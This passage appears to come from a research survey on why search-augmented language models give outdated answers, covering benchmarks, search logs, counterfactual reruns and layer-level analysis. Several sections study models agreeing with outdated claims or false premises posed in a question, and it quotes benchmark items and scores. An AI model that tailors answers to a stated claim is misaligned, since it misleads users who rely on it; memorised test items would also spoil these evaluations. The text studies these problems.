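| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76 | 54 | 4 | 21 |

The current answer was in the prompt every time, so all of these errors are failures to use the evidence. Prompt length is a poor explanation, because going from two distracting passages to six lowered the largest model's share of correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Old stored knowledge may have contributed, since the facts changed in the second half of 2024 and the models' training data ended before then. But the largest model had the same stored knowledge without an outdated passage in the prompt, and it still answered 93% of questions correctly.

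The order of the passages also affected accuracy. Each passage carried the date of its last modification, and the models were told to prefer the most current information. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 42% of the time when the current passage came first and 70% when it came second. An evaluator who tested only one order would misjudge how well either model uses dates.

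Filtering out old pages before the model sees them can also remove current ones. When HoH's search engine ignored dates, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the outdated share to 50%, but also reduced the current share to 70%. This change therefore reduces one cause of evidence-use failure but creates more retrieval failures.

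A model could score perfectly on HoH by always trusting the latest date, because the outdated passages are earlier versions of the same articles and the newest version is always right. The latest date is a much less reliable guide on the web. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their outdated documents are much more alike than those on the web.

When a question asks about a past year, a model can't rely on giving the most recent answer. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) asked questions such as "What team did LeBron James play for in 2014?" and supplied either the version of his Wikipedia page closest to that year or the latest one. Both versions would normally mention the right team, but the latest also mentions the teams he joined afterwards.

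Without a document, Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% of these questions correctly. With the full text of the latest version, it kept only 76% of those correct answers and corrected 62% of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy was therefore

0.62 × 0.76 + 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.71.

The model scored 9 points higher overall with the document, but it got about 15% of all questions wrong that it had answered correctly from stored knowledge. Some of those answers might have changed on a rerun anyway. Giving the model only the relevant extracts worked better, as it kept 90% of its correct answers and corrected 77% of the wrong ones.

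SealQA tests a similar problem with real search results. Six researchers spent eight months writing questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. The main collection has 254 questions, including a harder core of 111. For the core, Pham and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout all failed to answer in 10 to 15 attempts. Those models score zero on it by design, and failure rates on SealQA are weak evidence of how often assistants fail on everyday questions.

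GPT-5, released in August 2025 and now several generations old, correctly answered 38% of the 254 questions without search and 64% with it. On the core, the figures were 15% and 43%. Putting Google results in DeepSeek-R1's prompt, rather than having it search for itself, lowered its score from 22% to 11%. Pham and colleagues warn that because SealQA's questions and answers are public, later models may have been trained on them, and an assistant with search may find the dataset itself.

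Pham and colleagues labeled each question by whether they expected its search results to be conflicting, with both right and wrong answers, or unhelpful, with no right answer. In principle, this separates failures to use evidence from failures to retrieve it. OpenAI's o3 answered 35% of the conflicting group and 30% of the unhelpful group correctly. There were so few questions that the standard error of this difference is about 6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The labels also describe what Google was expected to return for the question, but o3 writes its own queries and may have received quite different pages.

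### Labelling how fast an answer changes

Information about how quickly an answer goes out of date can improve a system's search decisions. Piryani and colleagues collected 4,031 questions for RecencyQA and sorted them into twelve classes by how soon their answers change, from within an hour to never. They also marked 1,121 questions whose rate of change depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, changes within hours during the Games and not at all between them.

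The chance that stored knowledge is out of date depends on this rate and on the age of the training data. If an answer changes at random, on average once every T years, then the probability that it has changed at least once in the t years since the training cutoff is

1 − e^(−t/T).

Twenty months after the cutoff, the probability that the answer has changed is 34% for an office that changes hands every four years on average, and 13% for one that changes hands every twelve, roughly like the papacy in recent times. For a daily price, it is practically 100%. A system that searched only when this probability exceeded 20% would look up the price and the holder of the four-year office, and would answer the pope question from memory.

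Piryani and colleagues had six models assign the labels from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B did best after seeing a few examples, matching the label 52% of the time and coming within one class of it 79% of the time. The labels are uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B produced them by voting 13 times on each question, and people who checked 240 questions agreed with the label 76% of the time, so a model's answer may be right even when it differs from the label.

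The models did worse when circumstances changed. Piryani and colleagues paired each question whose answer changes at a variable rate with two short descriptions of the situation that called for different labels. Gemma labeled 47% of the questions correctly in one situation and 45% in the other, but only 15% in both. If the two results were independent, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time. The shortfall suggests that Gemma often gave the same label in both situations, so at least one was wrong.

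These results concern only the judgement behind a search decision, because the models neither searched nor answered the questions. A wrong label therefore shows only that a missed search is plausible. SealQA is more informative about how the rate of change affects actual answers, because its questions carry FreshQA's simpler labels and the models answered them with and without search. Without search, GPT-4.1 got 22% of the never-changing answers right and 2% of the fast-changing ones. With search, it got 18% and 17%, so search helped where its stored knowledge was likely to be old. With search results in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 33% to 15% on the never-changing answers and from 24% to 10% on the slow-changing ones, while its score on the fast-changing ones rose from 6% to 8%. About half of the loss was on answers that couldn't have gone out of date, and skipping the search for those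 questions would have avoided it.

### The same questions with three sources of law

Law is a useful test because a new rule can reverse an answer on a known date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote questions about German statutes that had changed. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant objects by email to the end of his lease, and the landlord replies that the objection needed a handwritten signature. That was true until the end of 2024, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

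ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 115 questions about legal changes that took effect after both models' training cutoffs. They used stored knowledge, web search or a curated collection of statutes. For the curated collection, a program read the date in the question, kept only the provisions in force on that day and passed the most relevant ones to the model. The table gives the percentage of answers with a perfect score on three criteria. Its results for the curated collection are from a version that selected provisions by similarity to the question. A second version, which selected them from the statute's table of contents, did about as well.

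| Source | Model | Right outcome | Right version of the law | Right reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stored knowledge | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Web search | ChatGPT-5.1 | 47 | 17 | 3 |
| Web search | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63 | 56 | 17 |
| Curated collection | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
| Curated collection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87 | 70 | 51 |

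The first row shows the danger of scoring only the final answer. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases but never gave fully correct reasoning. Prior and colleagues point out that many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so a guesser would get about half of those right. Because the questions depend on a change in the law, a model that usually applies the old rule would be expected to score below half. Claude scored lower partly because it declined to answer 22 times, as the instructions told it to do when it lacked information.

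Comparing the three sources also narrows down the cause. Both models could answer most of the questions when they had the right provision, so their poor scores from stored knowledge reflect missing information more than an inability to apply the law. Web search supplied much of that information to Claude but apparently little of it to ChatGPT, which applied the right version in only 17% of cases. Searching was optional for ChatGPT, so it may not have searched. It may also have found old text, or found the new text and not used it, and the scores don't show which happened. Comparing web search with the curated collection doesn't isolate a single cause either, because the collection always retrieves something, uses only official wording and removes provisions from the wrong period.

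Even with the curated collection, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. In some of the others, the model failed to use the evidence correctly, although the program may also have missed a provision that the model needed. A language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers.

A further 197 questions require an older version of the law, so a model that always relies on the latest page would fail them, though it would do well on HoH. One question concerns a blood test that a police officer ordered in March 2017, five months before the law changed to allow this without a judge. Prior and colleagues gave these questions to newer models. On those that involved a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome in 50% of cases from stored knowledge, 47% with web search and 73% with either form of the curated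 collection. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on cases dated after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The difference was not significant with the other sources.

### What the sets leave out

None of these question sets includes information about the person asking, so they can't be used to detect errors caused by tailoring the answer to that person.

Some of the questions come close to testing whether a model tailors its answer to the user. FreshQA and SealQA include questions with false premises, but no neutral versions of them, so an evaluator can't tell whether the premise caused the error. SealQA also has only 11 such questions. Nakshatri and colleagues asked pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a data service keeps records for 90 days and whether it keeps them for 14. On facts that hadn't changed, the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models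 they tested agreed with 81% of the true suggestions and 63% of the false ones. A tendency to say yes would explain this without sycophancy, since nobody had expressed a belief.

HoH and evolveQA would be easy to adapt because they already include the outdated answer that a user might believe. An experimenter could ask each question once as written and once after a remark that asserts the outdated answer.

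| Question set | Questions | What the model can use | What it helps to separate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTimeQA | About 5,000 | News articles | Current from outdated knowledge | The answer key needs constant updating |
| FreshQA | 600 | Google results | Errors on fast-changing facts from errors on stable ones | People have to update the key by hand |
| evolveQA | 717 to 922, depending on the model | Stored knowledge only | Stale answers from other errors | It doesn't test search |
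| TDBench | 7,881 | Stored knowledge, or rows from a table | Well-founded answers from lucky ones | The published scores don't single out stale answers |
| HoH | 96,124 | Current and outdated versions of Wikipedia articles | Retrieval failures from evidence-use failures | The newest version is always right |
| SealQA | 254, with a core of 111 | Stored knowledge, or web search results | Answers that search corrects from answers it spoils | The questions are unusually hard by design |
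| RecencyQA | 4,031 | The question, with or without a description of the situation | Misjudged rates of change, one reason for a missing search | The models neither search nor answer |
| Statute-law questions | 312, of which 115 concern changes after the cutoff | Stored knowledge, web search or a curated collection | Missing information from poor use of it | The curated collection changes several steps at once |

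## What search records show: whether the assistant searched and what it read

The scores on the German statute questions couldn't explain why web search had helped ChatGPT-5.1 so little. A search record can often explain such a result because it logs what the assistant did between question and answer, including its queries, the results, the pages it opened and the pages it cited.

### What a record contains and what it rules out

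Developers who use a model through an API receive a record with each answer, and its contents differ by company. OpenAI logs three actions: searching the web, opening a page and looking for words within a page. The log usually includes the queries. Developers can also request the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Anthropic returns each query and the address, title and age of each result, but encrypts the text, so developers can read only the extracts of up to 150 characters that come with citations. Google returns Gemini's queries and the pages it cited, but doesn't list the other results.

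If a complete record shows no search, the error can't have come from failed retrieval or misuse of retrieved evidence. It could still have come from outdated stored knowledge, fabrication or deference to the user. If a search ran and no result contained the current answer, retrieval failed, and the query may show why. An outdated name in the query can come from the model or from the user. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that users of four chatbots donated for research and found that the words in an assistant's first query came mostly from the conversation so far.

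If the model opened a page and received the passage with the current answer, retrieval worked. The search record can't show why the model still gave the old answer. The model may have relied on its stored knowledge, an older page or what the user said.

In an intermediate case, the search lists the right page but the model never opens it. This counts as an evidence-use failure because the search returned the page. But the model may have seen only a title and two lines of text, so the fix is to make it read more rather than trust evidence more.

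### Whether the assistant searched

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) audited the search decisions of five commercial models with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which to their knowledge was after the models' training cutoffs. One example was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were general-knowledge questions, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "not enough information". The right approach was to search on the news questions and answer the others from memory.

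Two scores, each from −1 to 1, summarise how closely a model followed that policy. The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the news questions:

NAS = (questions searched and answered correctly − questions where the model ignored its gap in knowledge) / all news questions.

A model counts as ignoring the gap if it doesn't search, unless it still answers correctly for a reason that a judge model accepts. Correct answers of this kind count as neutral, as do searches that don't lead to a correct answer. The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) is the share of general questions that the model answered correctly and for a sound reason without searching, minus the share on which it searched or abstained.

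The table leaves out the fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the audit failed to measure its searches. The first four columns of figures are percentages.

| Model | Searched, news questions | Searched, general questions | News: wrong after a search | News: wrong without a search | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
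| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64 | 11 | 4.1 | 0.0 | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.5 | −0.51 | 0.80 |

Mistral Small was right 38 of the 39 times it searched on a news question, and 20 of its 21 wrong answers came without a search, so the obvious fix for that model is to improve how it decides when to search. GPT-5 mini gave only seven wrong answers, five of them after a search, so more searching would help it little. Mistral also abstained without searching on 47% of the news questions. The NAS obscures this by penalising an abstention as heavily as a wrong answer, although an abstention misleads nobody.

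The models also searched more often when a news question contained a hint of time, such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such a hint and 82% of those without, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. About 58% of the news questions contained a hint, compared with one of the 200 general questions. These were different questions, not reworded versions of the same ones, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that an assistant is less likely to search when asked "Who is the pope?" than when asked a question that mentions the current year.

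The audit has serious faults, most of which Pathirage and Srijomkwan report themselves. Their program logged a search whenever Gemini replied, so Gemini's search rate of 100% is meaningless. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the program logged a search whenever the reply had more than one block of content. Haiku abstained after 79 of its 124 apparent searches on news questions, and 31 of those times it gave a reason that mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, so the search results may never have reached the final answer. Nobody stored the raw replies, so this can't be checked. Every model except GPT-5 mini was told to search only for current or obscure facts. Some answers in the key are also wrong. One question dates a television premiere to Sunday 18 November 2025, but that date was a Tuesday.

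*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested somewhat newer models, and its current version reports runs from August 2026. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 288 questions about facts that had changed since their cutoffs. They searched for 88% to 94% of the questions, though the questions contained cues such as "currently", which probably encouraged searching. Their accuracy was only 61% to 71%.

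Every answer given without a search was wrong, so we can calculate how many errors were made without one. GPT-5 mini hadn't searched on 36 of the about 91 questions it got wrong (40%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hadn't searched on 18 of about 97 (19%). Most errors therefore happened after a search, even though none of these models searched every time.

Two annotators sorted a sample of the errors that followed a search. Depending on the model, they attributed 39% to 47% of these errors to a poor query, 40% to 53% to outdated or inadequate sources, and 7% to 16% to a failure to use good evidence. GPT-5's three shares add up to 107%, so at least one is wrong. When Kale replaced the built-in search with a fixed procedure that always ran a Google search and summarised the top two results, accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. Part of that gain must come from never skipping the search, but the gain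 also shows that the current answers were usually easy to find.

The last two categories can be hard to tell apart, so their percentages are less certain than they look. Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, one model searched for "Summer Olympics host cities", cited Wikipedia's list and answered Tokyo, although the list includes Paris. Kale classes this as a failure to use evidence. But Kale also notes that the built-in tools don't show which results the model used in its answer. If the model received only an extract that stopped before the row for Paris, the error was a retrieval failure.

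A low search rate isn't always a fault. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to several models, and GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them while Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 83%. The developers' instructions explain part of such differences. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat itself. On the prompts where Claude had searched, a judge model rated its answers slightly more factual with search turned off, at 3.41 out of 5 against 3.29. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat had searched, its answers scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search also makes models worse at declining questions that have no answer.

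### Answers from snippets

An assistant that has searched may still have read very little. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among their models. The facts, each with an old and a current value, cover drug labels, company finances, sports transfers, deaths, senior executive changes and chemical classifications. About 120 unchanged facts served as controls.

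In the live condition, GPT-5.6 Luna used OpenAI's own web search. In the frozen condition, Luna and six configurations of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) received the same ten results for a given fact, whatever query they wrote. The results always included the page with the current answer, because Walters and colleagues inserted it if the search engine hadn't ranked it in the top ten. A bad query or a missing page therefore can't explain any error in the frozen runs.

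Luna searched in all 1,747 live runs on changed facts, so none of its errors there came from failing to search. Every prompt gave the day's date, which may have encouraged it to search. In 54% of those runs, it opened no page and relied on the snippets, the short extracts in the list of results. It still answered 93.5% of the plain open questions correctly, excluding those it abstained on.

In the frozen runs, the models gave a stale answer 6.4% of the time when they opened no page (87 of 1,366), 1.7% when they opened a page without citing it, and 1.3% when they cited a page they had opened (8 of 632). Runs without an opened page made up less than half of the total but produced 78% of the stale answers.

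This is an association, and several things besides reading could produce it, because the models chose when to open a page. Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, opened no page in 76% of its runs and was also the least accurate on open questions. Some questions were also harder for all the models. On questions where Luna had given a stale answer live, 13% of the frozen runs gave stale answers, compared with 5% on other questions. If chance had decided which runs opened and cited a page, the formula from Tian and Pearl would apply. The relative risk of about 5 would then mean that opening and citing a page would have prevented at least 1 − 1/5, or 80%, of the stale answers from snippets.

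Comparing models doesn't show a simple benefit from opening pages either. Gemma 4 31B opened no page in 65% of its runs and gpt-oss-120b in 3%, but both answered about 92% of the open questions correctly. Luna opened no page in 54% of its runs with live search and 10% with frozen search, so how often a model opens pages depends on the search tool as well as the model. OpenAI lets developers set how much text from the search results reaches the model, so a model that opens no page may still read far more in one setup than in another.

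Sports transfers account for many of the stale answers. On these questions, the open-weight models gave stale answers 20% of the time when they relied on snippets alone and 2% of the time when they cited a page they had opened, although the second figure is one answer out of 48. At least one snippet named the new club for 72% of the transfers, and at least one named the old club for 70%. Many models must have seen both names and chosen the wrong one. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new text for only 8% of facts and the old text for none.

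Better search results don't guarantee that an assistant will read them. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), two open-weight models often didn't open the page with the right answer, even when it was the first result. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of pages with the right answer that the search found by 8.6 percentage points, while accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6.

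This evidence comes mostly from small or open-weight models. Luna, the only proprietary model that Walters and colleagues tested, is the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Larger assistants may read more, or use what they read better.

### Citations that contradict the answer

Some of the open questions asked for sources. The cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases (82%) when the answer was stale, and in 6 of 694 (0.9%) when it was current. A person confirmed every contradiction before it was counted.

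Part of this association follows from the definitions, because a stale answer that cites an up-to-date page must contradict it. But most of the stale answers did cite up-to-date pages, so a user who followed the link could catch the error. ChatGPT's answer about Pope Francis, which linked to a page that named Leo, is an example. Copilot's faithful report of an old NATO story is an example of the rarer case, in which the source is also out of date.

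The same thing happened when Walters and colleagues gave the models short lists of facts with one outdated line and asked whether each list was accurate. Among models that missed the outdated line, 58% of the citations for it contradicted what the model had accepted, compared with 1.4% among models that caught it.

### With the page already in the prompt

Walters and colleagues tested whether reading was the obstacle by asking three models whether each of 50 athletes who had changed clubs still played for their old one. The table shows how often the models accepted the outdated claim.

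| Model | No evidence | Ten search results | Current Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma hadn't opened a page in any of its 14 failures with search, and it made no errors when the page was put in its prompt. Failing to read pages looks like the main problem for both Gemma and gpt-oss-20b. However, putting the page in the prompt also removed the other nine search results, some of them old, which may account for part of the improvement.

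Qwen, by contrast, accepted one outdated claim with no evidence and 16 with search results. The old club's name in the snippets is a likelier cause of that increase than old stored knowledge or a general habit of agreeing. Qwen still accepted eight outdated claims when the prompt included the right page.

In a search, the question comes first and long pages follow, so the distance between the question and the evidence may also contribute to errors. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed checks of fact lists, repeating the full question after each opened page, and 41 of them (26%) were then correct. Some of those might have been correct on any second attempt.

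To study the errors that remain when the model has the page, the researchers looked inside three open-weight models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. A technique called the logit lens takes the numbers at an intermediate layer and applies the model's last step, which scores possible next words. This roughly shows which answer scores highest at that layer. A related technique, the Jacobian lens, gave broadly similar results.

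Each test prompt listed four facts about a player, including the old club, and asked for the current club. A second version added the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen succeeded, the new club took the lead in the upper layers and kept it. When Qwen failed, the new club led early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

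The changes in score support the same conclusion. When Qwen succeeded, adding the page raised the new club's score by 9.5 on average and lowered the old club's by 7.4. When it failed, the changes were 3.4 and 2.4. The page therefore had some effect even when Qwen gave the old answer, so it would be wrong to describe those errors as a failure to read the page.

But the prompt asserted the old club, so its late return could reflect either stored knowledge or the prompt, and this experiment can't separate them. The experiment also had only 13 failures for Qwen and nine for Gemma. Walters and colleagues didn't alter the layers to see whether the answer changed, so they describe the crossover but don't show what causes it.

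### Outdated or agreeable

A claim in the question can make the cause of an error harder to identify, as a live run about PayPal shows. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked Luna whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, which was limited to PayPal's site and included Chriss's name. It received 18 results, opened none, and said yes, citing an outdated article on the site.

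The record shows that Luna searched but opened no page. Luna may have relied on outdated information, or it may tend to agree with whatever claim it has to check. The claim may also have skewed the search, since a query containing Chriss's name favours pages about him. Asking the question in three ways helps to separate these causes. The table gives the answers we would expect from each cause alone.

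| Cause | Who is the chief executive? | Is it Chriss? | Is it Lores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge or search results | Chriss | Yes | No |
| A habit of agreeing | Lores | Yes | Yes |
| A query built around the name in the claim | Lores | Yes | Yes |

The open question separates outdated knowledge from the other causes. Fabrication and tailoring to the user would produce the same answers, so telling them apart requires holding the search results constant. The frozen runs do this by returning the same results for every query.

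Walters and colleagues tested the models with open questions and with claim checks, using an outdated and a current version of each claim. In the frozen runs, Gemma answered 92% of the open questions correctly but only 77% of the claim checks. For the other models without a reasoning variant like Gemma's, the two scores were within about three points of each other. In the live runs, Luna did better on claim checks (97.5%) than on open questions (93.5%), so there is little sign that claims in general misled it, whatever happened with PayPal.

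Gemma's gap is also hard to interpret, because the 77% combines outdated claims with current ones. A model that agreed with everything would gain on the current half what it lost on the outdated half, and wrongly rejecting current claims would also lower the score. An evaluator has to report the two halves separately before concluding that the problem is a tendency to agree. As in evolveQA's yes-or-no questions, no user had stated a belief that the model could tailor its answer to.

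The prompt format may hide some of the effect. Most prompts required a fixed verdict on the last line, usually with "cannot verify" as an option. In a test without search, requiring this verdict line lowered Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points compared with free prose. People chatting with an assistant don't normally require such a format.

### What outsiders can see of the record

The inferences above depend on complete records, which outsiders often lack. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that models gave in search mode in spring 2025. The logs showed no visited page for 24% of the answers from GPT-4o models and 34% of those from Gemini. However, 7% of the GPT-4o models' citations pointed to pages that weren't in their logs. Either the models cited those pages from memory or the logs left out pages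 they had visited, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI filtered its logs heavily. An empty log from that period is therefore weak evidence that no search ran.

Citations are an even less complete guide to what a model read. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and looked for support for each in the retrieved pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims had support only in retrieved pages that the answer didn't cite. If one of those claims is stale, the answer may not cite the page it came from. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page and may have come from stored knowledge.

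When Claude filters its search results with a program, Anthropic lets developers omit the raw results from the response. This keeps logs uncluttered but removes the evidence of what the filter discarded.

An evaluator who can't see a chat product's records might ask the company's model the same question through the API, but the API record may show a different search from the one behind the user's answer. In the donated conversations, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, but through the API they sent one at a time.

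## Running a failed question again with different evidence

In a *counterfactual rerun*, an investigator asks a failed question again with one thing changed. This can show what the assistant would have answered with better evidence, which even a complete search record can't. The obvious change is to supply gold evidence, meaning sources known to contain the correct answer. If the model still answers incorrectly, a better search would not have been enough. If it now answers correctly, the search may have been at fault, but a model that reads one good page correctly can still go wrong when that page is mixed in with twenty others.

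For this reason, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses two reruns, one with the gold evidence alone and one with that evidence mixed into the original search results. The paper's program, TREKTrace, combines these reruns with a check of the search record.

### One question through every branch

One of their examples is the question of who has won the most Grammy Awards for Album of the Year. The award also goes to engineers, and two of them, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, shared the record with four wins each until Ghenea won a fifth in February 2024. Suppose an assistant searches the web and answers that the two are still tied.

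A person first checks that the reference answer is right and the assistant's answer is wrong. TREKTrace then compares the URLs of the pages the search returned with those of the gold pages. If a gold page is missing, a judge model extracts its decisive fact, here Ghenea's fifth win, and the search still passes if the judge finds that fact in the returned pages.

If the search results don't contain the fact at all, a judge reads the queries. A search for "most Album of the Year wins 2023" specifies the wrong year, so the judge labels the error *pre-retrieval*. If the query was adequate, such as "most Album of the Year wins ever", but returned only old pages, the judge labels the error *retrieval*.

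The reruns happen whether or not the search succeeded. The model first gets only the gold pages. If it still answers that the record is shared, perhaps because it miscounts the rows in a table of winners, the label is *interpretation* and the testing stops. If it names Ghenea, it gets the question again with the original search results added. If it then goes back to the old answer that the record is shared, or names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among performing artists, the label is *distraction*, because it answered correctly with the gold pages alone.

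| Decisive fact in the search results? | Queries adequate? | Gold pages alone | Gold pages plus original results | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Right | Right | Pre-retrieval |
| No | Yes | Right | Right | Retrieval |
| No | Yes | Right | Wrong | Retrieval and distraction |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Not run | Retrieval and interpretation |
| Yes | Doesn't matter | Wrong | Not run | Interpretation |
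| Yes | Doesn't matter | Right | Wrong | Distraction |
| Yes | Doesn't matter | Right | Right | Randomness |

The double labels matter for repairs because fixing only one failure can leave the answer wrong. An assistant with both a retrieval and a distraction failure would still have called the record a tie even if its search had found the page about Ghenea's fifth win. The "randomness" label means only that the error didn't recur and that no other label applied. It also includes some cases in which a judge's verdict was missing.

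### Where the leading models failed

Hu and colleagues ran the program on TREKBench-Wild, a set of 144 questions about fast-changing facts. They took 49 from FreshQA, 64 from the harder core of SealQA, and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, a set written for agents that search in several steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, all of which now have successors.

| Model | All, no search | All, with search | FreshQA, with search | InfoDeepSeek, with search | SealQA, with search |
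|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 70 | 86 | 77 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 65 | 76 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35 | 58 | 73 | 65 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 51 | 76 | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 49 | 80 | 35 | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 17 | 40 | 71 | 23 | 25 |

Google's search tool doesn't return the full results that TREKTrace needs, so Gemini searched through an OpenAI model. Gemini's scores therefore don't measure Google's own product.

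Most failures came after a successful search. For GPT-5.4, 89% of the reviewed failures involved interpretation or distraction, and 28% involved queries or retrieval. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23%. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main cause, though interpretation errors became more common on the harder sets.

These percentages are based on few cases. They and the published significance tests are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The two models got 43 and 51 questions wrong, so the count leaves out 25 wrong answers from each. Most of these are probably due to errors in the answer key, which Hu and colleagues set aside before assigning causes. In 76% of the answer-key errors, the correct answer had changed since the key was written, and in another 10% the gold page no longer supported the key's answer.

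Two doctoral students reviewed 94 failures. They agreed with each other every time and with TREKTrace almost every time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 between the students and TREKTrace. In the few disagreements, TREKTrace had reported a retrieval failure although another page in the results contained the decisive fact. The students used TREKTrace's own reruns and definitions, so the high kappa shows that it applies its rules correctly but doesn't establish that its labels name the true causes.

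Changing only the search tool complicates the main finding. GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the questions correctly with OpenAI's search, but only 41% with Tavily, a search service for AI agents, and 36% with DuckDuckGo. With no search, it answered 49% correctly, more than with either Tavily or DuckDuckGo. The quality of the results, or how well the tool suits the model, must therefore matter a great deal. Poor results may well contain more misleading pages, in which case a bad search and a distracted model can both contribute to the same error.

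### Three kinds of misleading page

Search results change too quickly for anyone to repeat such a test exactly. Hu and colleagues therefore built TREKBench-Ctrl, which gives the same 144 questions a fixed set of documents. The gold evidence is always there, with up to 20 distractors of three kinds:

- outdated pages, such as one from 2023 about the tie between Coyne and Ghenea
- pages that answer a neighbouring question, such as which performing artist has won most often
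- untrustworthy pages, which are either old pages with a new date or copies of the gold page with a false answer written in

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The number of distractors is roughly the same in every row except the first.

| Documents besides the gold evidence | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 70 | 64 |
| Outdated pages | 65 | 64 | 57 |
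| Outdated pages and neighbouring questions | 56 | 62 | 51 |
| All three kinds, web addresses shown | 43 | 43 | 35 |
| All three kinds, web addresses hidden | 34 | 35 | 29 |

Even the scores in the first row are well below 100%, partly because the researchers didn't correct the errors in the original answer key. Outdated pages alone lowered these models' scores by six or seven points, a smaller drop than older models showed with a single outdated passage in the HoH experiments. A test that uses only old pages would therefore make current models look more robust than they are.

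The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates of outdated and gold documents, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7 points, and swapping the web addresses of untrustworthy and gold documents lowered it by 24 points. The false addresses were easy to spot, with names like "totally real news". When GPT-5.4 mini had to filter the documents before answering, its score with all three kinds and visible addresses rose from 43% to 58%. It could recognise many bad pages when asked, but often didn't do so unprompted.

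The last row is weaker evidence of a fault in the models. Their instructions were to look for the most recent value by comparing document dates, and the redated pages usually had newer dates than the gold page. Because the addresses were hidden, the models had little besides disagreement between the documents to suggest that those pages were unreliable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad judge an answer by the support available at the time, and by that standard some of these errors would be excusable. However, two people checked 30 of the questions and found that the distractors never kept them from identifying the right answer.

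### Diagnosis without gold pages or reruns

TREKTrace needs gold pages, which nobody has for most questions users ask. Earlier tools needed less. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer into single claims and compares each with a complete reference answer and the retrieved passages. It counts a wrong claim as noise from a passage if the claim appears there, and as hallucination if it appears in none of them.

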